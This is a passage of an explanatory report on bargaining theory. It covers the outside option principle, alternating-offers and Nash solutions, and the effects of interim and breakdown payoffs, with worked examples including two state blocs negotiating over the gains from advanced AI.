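# The outside option principle and which AI capabilities change a bargaining share

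## The basic model of bargaining over a shared gain

Bargaining theory is the branch of game theory that studies parties who would all gain from an agreement but prefer different terms. A party's outside option is what it gets if it ends the bargaining for good and finds another partner or acts alone. Under the outside option principle, one of the theory's results, this option raises the party's share only if it is worth more than the deal the party would have got without it. Economists derived the principle in the 1980s from a model in which two parties take turns making offers. They have applied it mostly to prices and wages, but the same reasoning applies to governments or companies negotiating about advanced AI.

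The economist Abhinay Muthoo uses a house sale as an example. The seller will accept £50,000 or more, and the buyer will pay up to £70,000. If they are equally patient and know each other's limits, they can expect to settle at about £60,000. A second buyer then offers the seller £59,000, and the seller tells the first buyer about it.

On the common view, the news raises the price, because any better fallback helps the seller. Walking away used to leave her with a house worth £50,000 to her, and now it brings her £59,000. That leaves £11,000 between her fallback and the first buyer's limit, and splitting it evenly gives a price of £64,500. On the outside option principle, the price stays at £60,000. The seller is threatening to give up £60,000 to get £59,000, and the first buyer has no reason to pay her not to. If the rival offer were £62,000, the first buyer would have to match it but would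 pay no more than that, whereas on the common view he would pay £66,000.

The £20,000 between the two limits is the total gain the parties can divide if they agree. A party's share is the part it receives under the agreement. At £60,000 each side gets half. This is also its default share, the amount it gets from bargaining when nobody's outside option matters. On a scale where the total gain is 100, the rival's £59,000 is worth 45 to the seller, which is less than its default share of 50.

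### Two blocs and 100 units

Two blocs of states, A and B, can gain 100 units from advanced AI if they agree on terms. The 100 includes what each could have gained alone, just as the £20,000 includes the £9,000 that the seller could have made from the rival. If A could gain 30 alone, those 30 are part of the 100, and A does not receive them before the bargaining starts.

Such parties would bargain over limits on development, access to models and chips, and shares of the proceeds. Actual talks are much narrower so far. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the US and Chinese governments would open a dialogue by November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), expected it to cover methods of testing models before release,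 human control and a channel for reporting serious incidents.

Limits on development do not come in units, but the example assumes that each bloc can put a value on every possible agreement, and that money, chips or access can make up for whatever one side gives away. The theory also assumes that the bargainers are highly rational, equally skilled and able to compare accurately their desires for different things. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) adopt these assumptions from the mathematician John Nash in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*. They leave aside what a just agreement would be and how a negotiator could improve.

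### Offers, delay and credible threats

Economists long thought that these assumptions were too weak to determine how the gain is divided, and attributed the rest to a vague "bargaining ability". One way to get a definite answer is to specify who may make an offer, and when. Osborne (2018), in *ECO2030*, a set of lecture slides, starts with the simplest such game. A proposes a division of the 100, B accepts or refuses, and both get nothing if B refuses. B does better by accepting any positive amount, so A proposes to keep everything and B accepts. If B may refuse and make one counteroffer, and neither loses anything from the delay, B gets the whole 100 instead.

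Delay usually makes a payoff worth less. The discount factor, δ, is the fraction of its value that a payoff keeps when it arrives one round later, so a patient party has a δ near 1. Suppose δ is 0.9 for both blocs. In the two-round game, B can expect the whole 100 in the second round, which is worth 90 in the first, so A has to offer B 90 at once and keeps 10. Working backwards from the last round in the same way gives the division for any number of rounds.

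| Rounds allowed | Who makes the last offer | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | B | 10 | 90 |
| 3 | A | 91 | 9 |
| 4 | B | 18.1 | 81.9 |
| 5 | A | 83.7 | 16.3 |
| 20 | B | 46.2 | 53.8 |
| 21 | A | 58.4 | 41.6 |
| 50 | B | 52.4 | 47.6 |
| 51 | A | 52.9 | 47.1 |

When the deadline is near, the split depends almost entirely on who makes the last offer. As the deadline moves further away, the advantage of making that offer shrinks, and A's share approaches about 52.6.

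Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 paper removed the deadline. In his alternating-offers game, A proposes a division, B accepts or makes a counteroffer a round later, and they keep taking turns until one accepts, with no limit on the number of rounds. Because there is no last round, the game can't be solved by working backwards. Suppose A threatens to refuse anything below 80. If B believes this, B can do no better than concede 80, and the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by changing its strategy while the other keeps to its own. The same would be true if A demanded 20 or 95, so Nash equilibrium alone allows any division.

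The problem is resolved by asking whether A would carry out its threat. Suppose B offers 75. If A refuses, the best it can get under its own plan is 80 one round later, which at δ = 0.9 is worth only 72 today, so A would take the 75. A threat is credible if the party making it would want to carry it out when refused. A's threat fails this test, so it is idle. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies in which every threat and promise would be worth carrying out when the time came, including in situations that the parties never reach. Binmore and colleagues adopt this test in their survey because, like the strategist Thomas Schelling, they doubt that parties can often bind themselves to a final offer. If a party can bind itself, the analysis changes a great deal.

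Rubinstein found that his game has exactly one subgame-perfect equilibrium. The division itself takes two lines to find. Every round in which a given bloc proposes looks the same as every other such round, since the same endless future lies ahead of it. Set the total gain at 1 and let x be the share that a proposer gets. A responder who refuses becomes the proposer one round later and gets x then, which is worth δx now. The proposer has to leave the responder that much and has no reason to leave more, so 1 − x = δx, and

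x = 1/(1 + δ).

The other side gets δ/(1 + δ). At δ = 0.9 the shares are 52.6 and 47.4 units out of 100, which the values in the table were approaching. B accepts the first offer, so there is no delay, but the possibility of delay determines the shares.

Avner Shaked and John Sutton found a short argument that no other subgame-perfect equilibrium exists, even one with complicated strategies that depend on past offers. Let M be the most, and m the least, that a proposer gets in any subgame-perfect equilibrium. A responder who refuses gets at most M a round later, which is worth δM now, so it will accept anything above δM. The proposer can therefore secure 1 − δM, which means m is at least 1 − δM. A responder can also refuse and get at least m a round later, which is worth δm now, so M is at most 1 − δm. Together, these bounds imply that M − m is at most δ(M − m). Since δ is below 1, M and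 m must be equal.

When the blocs differ in patience, with discount factors δA and δB, the first proposer A gets a share of (1 − δB)/(1 − δAδB). Small differences in patience change this share a lot. If a one-round delay leaves A with 95 per cent of the value and B with 90 per cent, A gets 69 per cent of the gain, compared with 52.6 per cent when both keep 90.

Part of A's advantage comes merely from going first, and it shrinks as the rounds get shorter. With equal discount factors of 0.99 the split is already 50.25 to 49.75, and in the limit it is half and half. For unequal parties, economists describe impatience by a discount rate ρ, the speed at which a payoff loses value over time, because a rate does not depend on how long a round lasts. As rounds become very short, A's share tends to

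ρB/(ρA + ρB).

If delay reduces the value of the gain by 4 per cent a year for A and 6 per cent for B, A ends up with 60 units and B with 40, whoever makes the first offer. In the model, a more patient bloc, meaning one that loses less from each month without an agreement, gets a larger share without having to threaten anything.

The result depends on how delay reduces the parties' payoffs. If each party loses a fixed amount per round instead of a fraction of its payoff, the outcome becomes extreme. When A proposes first and loses 2 units a round while B loses 3, A gets all 100 units. If A loses 3 and B loses 2, A gets only 2 units. When both lose the same amount, there are many equilibria, and in some of them the parties delay before they agree.

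The equilibrium may also fail to be unique in games with ordinary discounting. If the parties can divide a dollar only into whole cents and both discount factors exceed 0.99, any division can be an equilibrium, though Binmore and colleagues think that real bargainers usually measure money in finer units than time. When three parties take turns proposing and must all consent, any division can also be an equilibrium if δ is at least one half. The model gives a unique division when two parties divide something finely divisible and lose a steady fraction of it by waiting.

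### Nash's solution and splitting the difference

Nash had approached the problem in 1950 without modelling any offers. He laid down conditions that a reasonable agreement should meet and proved that only one rule meets them all. The rule needs a status quo, that is, a payoff for each party if they fail to agree, which we can write as qA and qB. Among all the feasible agreements, the Nash bargaining solution is the one with the largest product of the two parties' gains over the status quo:

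(uA − qA) × (uB − qB),

where uA and uB are what the agreement is worth to each. When the parties divide a fixed sum and value every unit alike, the product is largest where the two gains are equal. So each party gets its no-deal payoff plus half of what remains, and this is the split-the-difference rule. With no-deal payoffs of zero, the blocs get 50 each.

Yildiz, in *Nash meets Rubinstein in final-offer arbitration*, calls Nash's solution and Rubinstein's the two pillars of bargaining theory. They have quite different starting points but give nearly the same answer when the parties are patient. In the running example, at δ = 0.9, A would propose 52.6 for itself and 47.4 for B, and B would propose the reverse. Both proposals have the same Nash product, about 2,493, and they lie on either side of the 50–50 split, where the product reaches its maximum of 2,500. As rounds shorten, the two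 proposals move towards each other, and so towards that split. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) showed that this happens whether the parties agree because they are impatient or because they fear that the talks will break down.

This lets economists skip the offers and counteroffers and apply Nash's formula, which is much easier to use. They still have to choose the status quo values, and the usual shortcut is to use whatever each party would get by leaving. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein note that this is common in models of wage negotiations, and Binmore, Shaked and Sutton call it naive in *An outside option experiment* (1989). The £64,500 in the house sale comes from this shortcut.

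Suppose bloc A can get 30 units by going its own way and bloc B can get 10. The shortcut of splitting the difference gives each bloc its outside option plus half of the remaining 60, so A gets 60 and B gets 40. Every unit that A adds to its outside option adds half a unit to its share, and B has the same incentive to improve its own option. In the alternating-offers game with short rounds and equal patience, the split stays at 50–50, because neither bloc would leave a deal worth 50 for 30 or for 10. A's option of leaving has no effect on the terms until it is worth more than 50. However, payoffs that arrive while the talks continue, or after a collapse that neither side chose, can move the split even when they are small.

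## Why a weak outside option changes nothing

Rubinstein's alternating-offers game doesn't let either side leave, so it doesn't include bloc A's outside option of 30 or bloc B's of 10. The outside option principle comes from adding the right to leave as a move and solving the game again.

### The right to leave

When bloc B refuses an offer from bloc A, it can now either make a counteroffer one round later or end the talks for good. The same holds for A when B proposes. If either bloc leaves, A gets its outside option eA and B gets its outside option eB. Both options are on the same scale as the total gain, which is 1 in the formulas. Both blocs discount outside options and agreements by the same factor δ per round, so an option worth 0.4 if taken today is worth only 0.4δ today if taken a round from now.

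A bloc can leave only right after refusing an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to save the deal. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein think this rule captures traditional face-to-face bargaining, in which nobody leaves without first hearing the other side's proposal. The result below depends on this rule and does not hold under some other exit rules.

### Bounds on what a proposer can get

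The short uniqueness argument for the basic game comes from Shaked and Sutton (1984), *Involuntary Unemployment as a Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, and carries over almost unchanged to the game with exit. Let MA and mA be the most and the least that A can get in any subgame-perfect equilibrium of a game in which A is about to propose. Let MB and mB be the corresponding amounts for B when B is about to propose. The aim is to show that MA = mA and MB = mB.

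Start with the most that B can hope for if it refuses A's offer. It can leave and get eB at once. Or it can stay and propose, which brings at most MB a round later, worth δMB now. B can't do better than the larger of these two amounts, written max(eB, δMB), so it accepts any offer above that. A can therefore secure the rest for itself:

mA ≥ 1 − max(eB, δMB).

Now take the least that B can be sure of. It can always refuse and leave with eB. It can also refuse and stay, which brings at least mB a round later, worth δmB now. Whatever A does, B ends up with at least the larger of the two. If the options together are worth no more than the total gain, the blocs' payoffs can't add up to more than 1, and A can't get more than what B leaves over:

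MA ≤ 1 − max(eB, δmB).

Subtracting the first line from the second shows how far apart A's best and worst payoffs can be:

MA − mA ≤ max(eB, δMB) − max(eB, δmB).

If eB is smaller than both δMB and δmB, it drops out and the right-hand side is δ(MB − mB). If eB is larger than both, the right-hand side is zero. If eB lies between them, the right-hand side is between zero and δ(MB − mB). In every case, A's range of possible payoffs is at most δ times as wide as B's. The same argument with the roles swapped shows that B's range is at most δ times as wide as A's. A's range is therefore at most δ² times as wide as itself, and since δ is below 1, its width must be zero.

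So each bloc has exactly one equilibrium payoff as a proposer. Call these payoffs xA and xB. The inequalities become equations:

xA = 1 − max(eB, δxB) and xB = 1 − max(eA, δxA).

The argument also rules out delay. A gets xA and B gets at least 1 − xA, so together they receive the whole gain. Any delay would have reduced that total, so B must be accepting A's first offer.

### Solving for the shares

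When both options are small, δxB is larger than eB and δxA is larger than eA. The options then drop out of the equations, and the solution is Rubinstein's, with 1/(1 + δ) for the proposer and δ/(1 + δ) for the responder. An option starts to matter when it exceeds δ/(1 + δ), the responder's default share. A responder with such an option would rather leave than accept the default share or wait to propose.

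Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein state the theorem for outside options that add up to less than 2δ/(1 + δ). The game then has a unique subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which neither bloc leaves. If A proposes first, the shares are as follows.

| Outside options | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|
| Neither exceeds δ/(1 + δ) | 1/(1 + δ) | δ/(1 + δ) |
| eB exceeds δ/(1 + δ) | 1 − eB | eB |
| eA exceeds δ/(1 + δ) | 1 − δ(1 − eA) | δ(1 − eA) |

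In the last row, A gets slightly more than its outside option is worth because it also moves first. If B refused A's offer, B would propose next and would have to give A eA to stop it from leaving. B would keep 1 − eA, which is worth δ(1 − eA) now, so A offers B exactly that and keeps the rest. With δ = 0.9 and an option worth 60 of the 100 units, A gets 64. The extra 4 units come from moving first, and they disappear as the rounds get shorter.

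Round length also explains a small exception to the principle. At δ = 0.9, an option of 50 raises A's share as first proposer from 52.6 to 55, although A would have got more than 50 without it. The option helps because A would be the responder a round later, and responders get only 47.4 by default. As rounds become very short, both defaults approach 50 and the exception disappears.

The sum in the theorem's condition, 2δ/(1 + δ), is twice the threshold, so at most one option can bind when the condition holds. At δ = 0.9 the sum is 94.7 units. If the options add up to between 94.7 and 100, the blocs still agree, but an option can bind at a lower value than usual. Suppose A's option is 60 and B's is 38. A's option cuts what B can expect from bargaining to 36, so B's option binds and B gets 38. Cunyat (1998), in *Strategic Negotiations and Outside Options*, makes the general point that the credibility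 of one party's option depends on the other's. The range of totals where this happens is narrow, and at δ = 0.99 it runs only from 99.5 to 100.

If the options add up to more than 100, there is no deal. When A can get 60 alone and B can get 50, no division of 100 gives both as much as they would get by leaving. Waiting makes the options less valuable, so B leaves in the first round. This outcome wastes nothing, because the blocs are better off apart.

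When the blocs differ in patience, each has its own threshold, which is again the share it would get by default as a responder. Suppose, as before, that A loses 4 per cent a year to delay and B loses 6 per cent, so that with short rounds A gets 60 and B gets 40. An option worth 50 is useless to A but lets B raise its share from 40 to 50, so a middling option helps the bloc in the weaker bargaining position more.

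### An option of 40 and an option of 60

Let δ be 0.9, let A propose first, and suppose that A has no outside option. Without any option, B would get 47.4.

If B has an outside option worth 40 and refuses A's offer of 47.4, it can leave with 40 or make a counteroffer and get 52.6 a round later, which is worth 47.4 today. B would make the counteroffer. A can work this out too, so B gains nothing by threatening to leave, and the split stays at 52.6 to 47.4.

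If B's outside option is worth 60, B would refuse an offer of 47.4 and leave, and A would get nothing. So A offers 60, B accepts, and A keeps 40.

The split-the-difference rule gives different answers in both cases, 40 + 30 = 70 in the first and 60 + 20 = 80 in the second.

| B's outside option | B's share with the right to leave (δ = 0.9) | B's share by splitting the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.4 | 50 |
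| 20 | 47.4 | 60 |
| 40 | 47.4 | 70 |
| 50 | 50 | 75 |
| 60 | 60 | 80 |
| 80 | 80 | 90 |

In the game with exit, adding a unit to B's outside option doesn't change B's share until the option reaches 47.4. Above that, each added unit raises B's share by a full unit. Under the split-the-difference rule, each added unit always raises it by half a unit. The two results differ most when the option is 47.4, by about 26 units.

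An option can also matter before it is available. Cunyat describes a model by Rubio in which the value of leaving changes from round to round, and the option affects the outcome if it exceeds δ/(1 + δ) in at least one round in which its holder can leave. Suppose B can't leave today but will be able to leave for 60 the next time it responds to an offer, two rounds from now. In that round, A would have to offer 60 and would keep 40. One round earlier, A would accept 36, because 40 a round later is worth 36, so B would offer 36 and keep 64. Getting 64 next round is worth 57.6 to B today, so A has to offer 57.6 now. If the same option is twenty rounds away, B's share today is only 48.9.

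### Why matching the option is enough

When A matches B's 60, 40 units remain, and neither bloc can get them without the other. An even split looks natural, so we can check what happens if B insists on one.

Suppose B refuses the 60 and demands 70. If B leaves, it gets the same 60 it just refused. If B stays and makes a counteroffer, A can refuse, wait a round, offer B 60 again and keep 40. Because of the delay, that 40 is worth 36 to A when B makes its counteroffer, so A accepts any counteroffer that leaves it at least 36. B can therefore get at most 64, one round later, which is worth 57.6 today, less than the 60 it refused.

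B gets no more than 60 because delay weakens its position. At a split of 60 to 40, B loses 6 units in each round of waiting and A loses only 4. If B could not leave, this difference would push its share back down to about half. The outside option keeps B's share from falling below 60, but it doesn't make A more eager to settle, which B would need to get more than 60.

The split-the-difference rule treats the 60 as something B already has while the two bargain over the rest. In the game, B must leave the talks to get the 60, so it can't have both the 60 and a deal. Muthoo (2009), in *Outside Options*, asks the same question about an academic economist who is bargaining with one university while holding a fixed offer from another. She must get at least the outside wage, but it is far from clear whether she will get more. According to the theorem, she gets more only if the offer played no part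 in the bargaining, and if the offer did raise her pay, the university pays exactly the outside wage.

### The policeman's threat

In an example from Muthoo's *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (2000), a policeman catches a criminal and bargains with him over a bribe. If they don't agree, the policeman can report him. Suppose the criminal is a thief with £10,000 of stolen money, and neither of them can use it until they settle. If the policeman reports the thief, the policeman gets nothing, and the thief loses the money and pays a penalty.

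The split-the-difference rule matches the intuition that a heavier penalty should mean a bigger bribe. With a penalty of £6,000, the thief gets minus £6,000 without a deal and the policeman gets zero. A deal is worth £16,000 more to the pair than no deal, so each gains £8,000 and the bribe is £8,000. With a penalty of £10,000, the policeman would get all of the money.

In the game with exit, equally patient parties settle on £5,000 whatever the penalty. The policeman gets none of the penalty, so if he refuses £5,000 and files his report, he ends up with nothing. His threat to report is therefore not credible, and raising the penalty to £100,000 would not make it so. Paying him a reward for reporting would change the bribe only if the reward exceeded £5,000. A reward of £3,000 would leave the bribe at £5,000, while a reward of £7,000 would raise it to £7,000.

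This assumes that the thief knows the policeman cares only about money. A policeman who would rather report a thief than take £5,000 has a binding outside option, so the thief has to offer more or go to court. It also assumes that the policeman can't commit in advance to reporting anyone who offers too little.

The formulas for the shares don't include the harm that one side's leaving does to the other. The shares are the same whether each party gets its own outside option when either leaves, as in Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, or the abandoned party gets nothing, as in the version Cunyat sets out. Suppose that if bloc A left, it would get 30 units and bloc B would lose 80. A's share would stay at about half, because A would have to give up 50 to get 30.

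### How economists arrived at the result

In their 1984 paper, Shaked and Sutton modelled a firm that bargains with a worker and may switch to a rival worker, subject to certain frictions. They wanted to explain how employed people can be better off than equally able unemployed people. The firm's outside option was to bargain with someone else, so they let the model determine that option's value and did not put it into Nash's formula.

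Abreu and Manea (2025), in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, trace the version with fixed options to work published between 1985 and 1989, starting with a 1985 paper by Ken Binmore. In the same year, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton circulated their outside option experiment as a London School of Economics working paper. Sutton (1986), in *Non-Cooperative Bargaining Theory*, introduced the new models informally to other economists. He chose one party's outside option as the case that best showed what the models added to Nash's theory.

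In a laboratory test by Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), the prediction from their strategic analysis did well against the conventional one. Rasmusen (2001), in his notes on Rubinstein's paper, still called the effect of exit options "peculiarly different" from that of a conventional threat point. According to Cunyat, most economists considered the question settled after 1989, though later models with other exit rules reopened it.

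Abreu and Manea study a case like Shaked and Sutton's, in which the alternative is another bargaining partner. A seller can trade with a buyer who values the good at h or with one who values it at a lower amount, l. If no one's behaviour in a round depends on what happened in earlier rounds, and the parties are very patient, the price is max(h/2, l). So if the first buyer values the good at 100, a second buyer who values it at 40 leaves the price at 50, while one who values it at 60 raises the price to 60.

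Nash's formula still works if outside options are kept out of the disagreement point. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) found that alternating offers lead to Nash's solution only with the "proper disagreement point". For two blocs that get nothing while they talk, that point is zero for each, and an outside option sets a minimum for its holder's share. If B's option is worth 60, the solution is the division that maximizes the product of the two shares while giving B at least 60. The product falls from 2,500 at 50–50 to 2,400 at 40–60 and keeps falling as B's share rises, so A gets 40 and B gets 60. The split-the-difference rule instead subtracts 60 from B's share before multiplying, which moves the maximum to 20 for A and 80 for B. That subtraction would be right if B got 60 whenever the two failed to agree this month, whether or not it chose to leave. In the game, B gets the 60 only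 by choosing to leave.

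## Three kinds of no-deal payoff and how each moves the split

Talks can fail without either bloc choosing to leave. The blocs may refuse each other's offers for years, or a war or a change of government may end the talks. Binmore and colleagues, in their 1989 survey, assign these cases separate payoffs. Besides its outside option, a party has a breakdown payoff, which is what it gets if an event outside its control ends the talks, and an interim payoff, which is what it receives while the parties have not yet agreed. Economists usually call the interim payoff an inside option. Unlike the outside option, these two affect the split without having to exceed a threshold.

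Rosenkranz and Schmitz (2002), in *Book Review of “Bargaining Theory with Applications” (Muthoo, 1999)*, give an example in which two parties divide 100 units, and without a deal one would get 10 and the other 70. If these payoffs are outside options and the parties are equally patient, the split is 30 to 70. If they are breakdown payoffs and only the fear of a breakdown pushes the parties to settle, the split is 20 to 80.

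Both results come from Nash's formula, but each uses a different status quo, or reference point. Binmore and colleagues set it at what the parties would get if they refused every offer for ever and neither walked out. This includes interim payoffs, which the parties would go on collecting, and breakdown payoffs, because the talks would collapse sooner or later. It excludes outside options, which a party gets only by walking out.

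Authors use different names for these payoffs. *Bargaining with Outside Options* (Binmore and Eguia, 2017) uses "deadlock point" for the payoffs from an endless impasse and "breakdown point" for what the parties get when one of them walks out. In this report, "breakdown" always means an event that neither party chose.

### Payoffs that arrive during the talks

Muthoo (1999), in *Inside Options*, uses another house sale, in which the seller benefits from the house for as long as she owns it. For illustration, suppose that living there is worth £2,500 a year to her and that she discounts the future at 5 per cent a year. Living there for ever is then worth 2,500/0.05, or £50,000, the lowest price she would take in the earlier example. Each month she lives there before a sale is worth about £208 to her.

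Let gA and gB be what the interim payoffs of blocs A and B would add up to if the disagreement lasted for ever. One round of disagreement then brings A an amount (1 − δ)gA, since all the later rounds together are worth δgA today. Write xA for A's share when A proposes, and yA for the smallest share that A accepts when B proposes. If A refuses an offer, it collects one round of its interim payoff and then makes its own proposal, so

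yA = (1 − δ)gA + δxA.

B is in the same position when A proposes:

1 − xA = (1 − δ)gB + δ(1 − yA).

Solving the two equations gives

xA = (1 − gB + δgA)/(1 + δ).

Without interim payoffs, this is Rubinstein's 1/(1 + δ). As the rounds become very short, A's share tends to

gA + ½(1 − gA − gB),

so equally patient parties each get their own g plus half of what remains. If A's interim payoff is worth 20 and B's is zero, A gets 60 and B gets 40. With longer rounds and δ = 0.9, A gets 62.1 when it proposes first and 57.9 when B does.

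A small interim payoff raises a bloc's share because the bloc loses less by waiting. Suppose both blocs discount at 5 per cent a year, so that an interim payoff worth 20 gives A 1 unit a year. At a 50–50 split, a year's delay reduces the value of each bloc's share by 2.5 units. A collects 1 unit in that year, so it loses only 1.5 and can hold out for more. At 60–40, A loses 3 units and collects 1, so its net loss is 2 units a year, the same as B's, and neither bloc has an advantage in waiting.

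By the same arithmetic, if living in the house were worth £2,950 a year to the seller, her interim payoff would be worth £59,000 and the price would be £64,500. The common view predicted the same price when a rival buyer offered her £59,000. The common view therefore gives the right price if the seller enjoys the £59,000 while she waits, but not if she must stop talking to the first buyer to get it.

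Binmore and colleagues apply the rule to wage bargaining during a strike. The reference point should be what the union and the firm each receive per day while the strike lasts. Suppose a day's work is worth £200, strike pay is £40 a day and the firm still earns £20 a day by selling its stock. The wage is then £40 plus half of the remaining £140, or £110. A job elsewhere at £100 a day would not change the wage, but one at £120 would raise it to £120.

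The formula for short rounds can also be written as ½ + ½(gA − gB), so only the difference between the two interim payoffs matters. Lowering B's interim payoff by 10 units raises A's share by 5, just as raising A's by 10 would. If A imposes sanctions until there is a deal, and they lower B's interim payoff by 10 units and A's by 4, A's share rises from 50 to 53. Unlike the policeman's report, these sanctions do harm without ending the talks.

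This calculation takes the sanctions as given. If A can decide each round whether to keep them up, that choice becomes part of the game, and B will consider whether A would really keep paying for them. Rosenkranz and Schmitz report a related difficulty from Muthoo's book. When a party can "burn money", for example by delaying the other's counteroffer, there can be several equilibria, some of them wasteful.

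If the blocs differ in patience, they divide the remainder in the same proportions as before, and A gets

gA + (1 − gA − gB) × ρB/(ρA + ρB).

Suppose again that A discounts at 4 per cent a year and B at 6 per cent, so A gets 60 by default. An interim payoff of 0.8 units a year is worth 20 to A if it lasts for ever, and raises A's share to 68. The same payoff is worth 13.3 to B, who is less patient, but it raises B's share from 40 to 48. The gain is 8 units in both cases because each unit a year adds 1/(ρA + ρB) to the share of whichever side receives it.

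### Payoffs from a collapse that neither side chose

Osborne presents a model without any discounting, like one of the two in the 1986 article by Binmore and colleagues. After each refusal there is a probability α that some outside event ends the talks, and the parties then get their breakdown payoffs, bA and bB. If A refuses an offer, it gets bA with probability α and otherwise makes its own proposal, so the smallest share it accepts is

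yA = (1 − α)xA + αbA.

This is the equation for interim payoffs with 1 − α in place of δ and bA in place of gA. A 10 per cent chance of collapse after each refusal, with a breakdown payoff of 20 for A and zero for B, gives A 62.1 as first proposer, as before. When the chance of collapse per round is very small, A's share tends to

bA + ½(1 − bA − bB).

The split-the-difference rule is therefore correct when the no-deal payoffs come from an accident and the parties lose nothing from delay itself. Cunyat lists this model among the cases where the outside option principle does not hold.

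A breakdown payoff of 20 helps A even though A can expect 50, because talks can collapse whether A wants them to or not. A higher breakdown payoff makes each refusal less risky for A, so B has to offer more to get A's consent. An option to leave does not have this effect because, as Osborne notes, a rational party takes it only when leaving is better than continuing to bargain.

Most negotiators face both delay and the risk of collapse. Let the talks collapse at a rate of λ a year, so that λ = 0.05 means roughly a 5 per cent chance of collapse in any one year. If the blocs refused every offer, A would get bA at some unknown later date. Discounting reduces its value today to

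qA = λbA/(λ + ρA),

and B's reference point qB has the same form. With λ = ρ = 0.05, the collapse would come after 20 years on average, and A's 20 units would count as 10. A then gets those 10 plus half of the remaining 90, or 55.

The share of 55 depends heavily on how likely a breakdown is. The next table keeps A's breakdown payoff at 20, B's at zero and both discount rates at 5 per cent.

| Rate of collapse per year (λ) | Value of the 20 in the reference point | A's share |
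|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 1 per cent | 3.3 | 51.7 |
| 5 per cent | 10 | 55 |
| 20 per cent | 16 | 58 |
| 45 per cent | 18 | 59 |

The risk of collapse also changes how the parties divide the remainder. Binmore and colleagues show that each party's bargaining weight is proportional to 1/(λ + ρ), where ρ is its own discount rate. A year of waiting lowers the value of a future deal by ρ because the deal comes later and by λ because it may never come. So A's share is

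qA + (1 − qA − qB) × (λ + ρB)/(2λ + ρA + ρB).

With discount rates of 4 per cent for A and 6 per cent for B, and no payoff for either after a collapse, A gets 60 if the talks can't collapse. If they collapse at a rate λ of 10 per cent a year, A gets only 53.3, because the risk is the same for both blocs and matters more than the small difference in their patience. When λ is much larger than both discount rates, the weights are nearly equal and the reference point is close to the breakdown payoffs. When λ is much smaller, the breakdown payoffs have little effect and the split depends mostly on patience.

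A negative breakdown payoff lowers its holder's share. In the earlier example of the thief with £10,000, the penalty did not affect the £5,000 bribe. Suppose now that other officers may come across the thief and the policeman while they haggle. If that happens, the thief loses the money and pays a £6,000 penalty, and the policeman gets nothing. If λ = ρ, the thief's reference point is −£3,000, and the bribe rises to £6,500. With a £10,000 penalty, it would be £7,500. If the risk of discovery were their only reason to hurry, the £6,000 penalty would raise the bribe to £8,000, the same as under the split-the-difference rule.

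### The same payoff in three forms

Suppose A has one no-deal payoff, B has none, both blocs are equally patient, and rounds are short. The size and kind of A's payoff then determine A's share of the 100 units.

| A's no-deal payoff | A's share if it is an outside option | A's share if it is an interim payoff | A's share if it is a breakdown payoff (λ = ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
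| 20 | 50 | 60 | 55 |
| 40 | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| 60 | 60 | 80 | 65 |
| 80 | 80 | 90 | 70 |

A payoff of 20 adds nothing to A's share as an outside option, 10 units as an interim payoff, and 5 as a breakdown payoff when λ = ρ. Each extra unit of interim payoff adds half a unit to A's share, and each extra unit of breakdown payoff adds a quarter of a unit when λ = ρ. An outside option above about 67 gives A a larger share than a breakdown payoff of the same size, because A can choose to leave but can't choose whether the talks collapse.

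The difference matters most when one alternative fills two of these roles. Suppose A could get 40 by developing AI alone. As an outside option, the 40 doesn't affect the split, since A expects 50 from a deal. But A would also develop alone if the talks collapsed for some other reason. If the rate of such collapses equals the discount rate, the 40 adds 20 to A's reference point, and A's share is 60. So A's unwillingness to walk out for the 40 makes it irrelevant only if the talks can't fail in any other way.

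### When an outside option binds

Interim and breakdown payoffs determine each party's default share, and therefore how good an outside option has to be before it binds. If neither bloc has any income during the talks, B needs an option worth more than 50. If A has an interim payoff of 20, B can expect only 40 from bargaining, so an option worth 45 binds. B then gets 45, and A gets 55 instead of 60. A's own threshold rises from 50 to 60. A bloc that earns more during the talks therefore makes its own threat to leave less credible and the other bloc's more credible.

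Once an outside option binds, small changes in the interim payoffs no longer affect the split. Muthoo's example is a married couple who bargain over how to run their life together. Their outside options are what each would get from a divorce, and their interim payoffs are what each gets from staying married without agreeing on much.

Suppose that a marriage on agreed terms is worth 100 units to a couple in total. If they stay married without agreeing, the marriage is worth 30 to the wife and 10 to the husband, and if they divorce, each gets 35. The default split gives her 60 and him 40, so neither gains by threatening to divorce. The terms depend on how well each copes with an unhappy marriage, and the wife copes better.

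If the husband's payoff from a divorce rises to 50, he would leave rather than accept 40, so the wife has to give him 50 and keeps 50. If married life without agreement became worth 40 to her instead of 30, the default split would be 65 to 35. If it became worth 20 to him instead of 10, the default split would be 55 to 45. He would still get 50 in both cases. As long as his default share is below his divorce payoff, he gets more only if that payoff rises, and his share rises by the same amount. The interim payoffs matter again once his default share exceeds his divorce payoff.

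The same holds when breakdown payoffs determine the default share. In Binmore and colleagues' general rule, the threshold for a party's outside option is what Nash's formula would give that party with the right reference point and weights.

### Questions that sort a capability

A capability that earns income while the talks go on gives its owner an interim payoff equal to the yearly income divided by the discount rate. Revenue from AI services that a bloc already sells can count as an interim payoff if the agreement would replace it, for instance because the blocs would pool their proceeds. Revenue that would continue unchanged after a deal does not affect the bargaining. If bloc A has 20 units of such revenue on top of the 100 that the two blocs are dividing, it keeps the 20, and the 100 still splits evenly.

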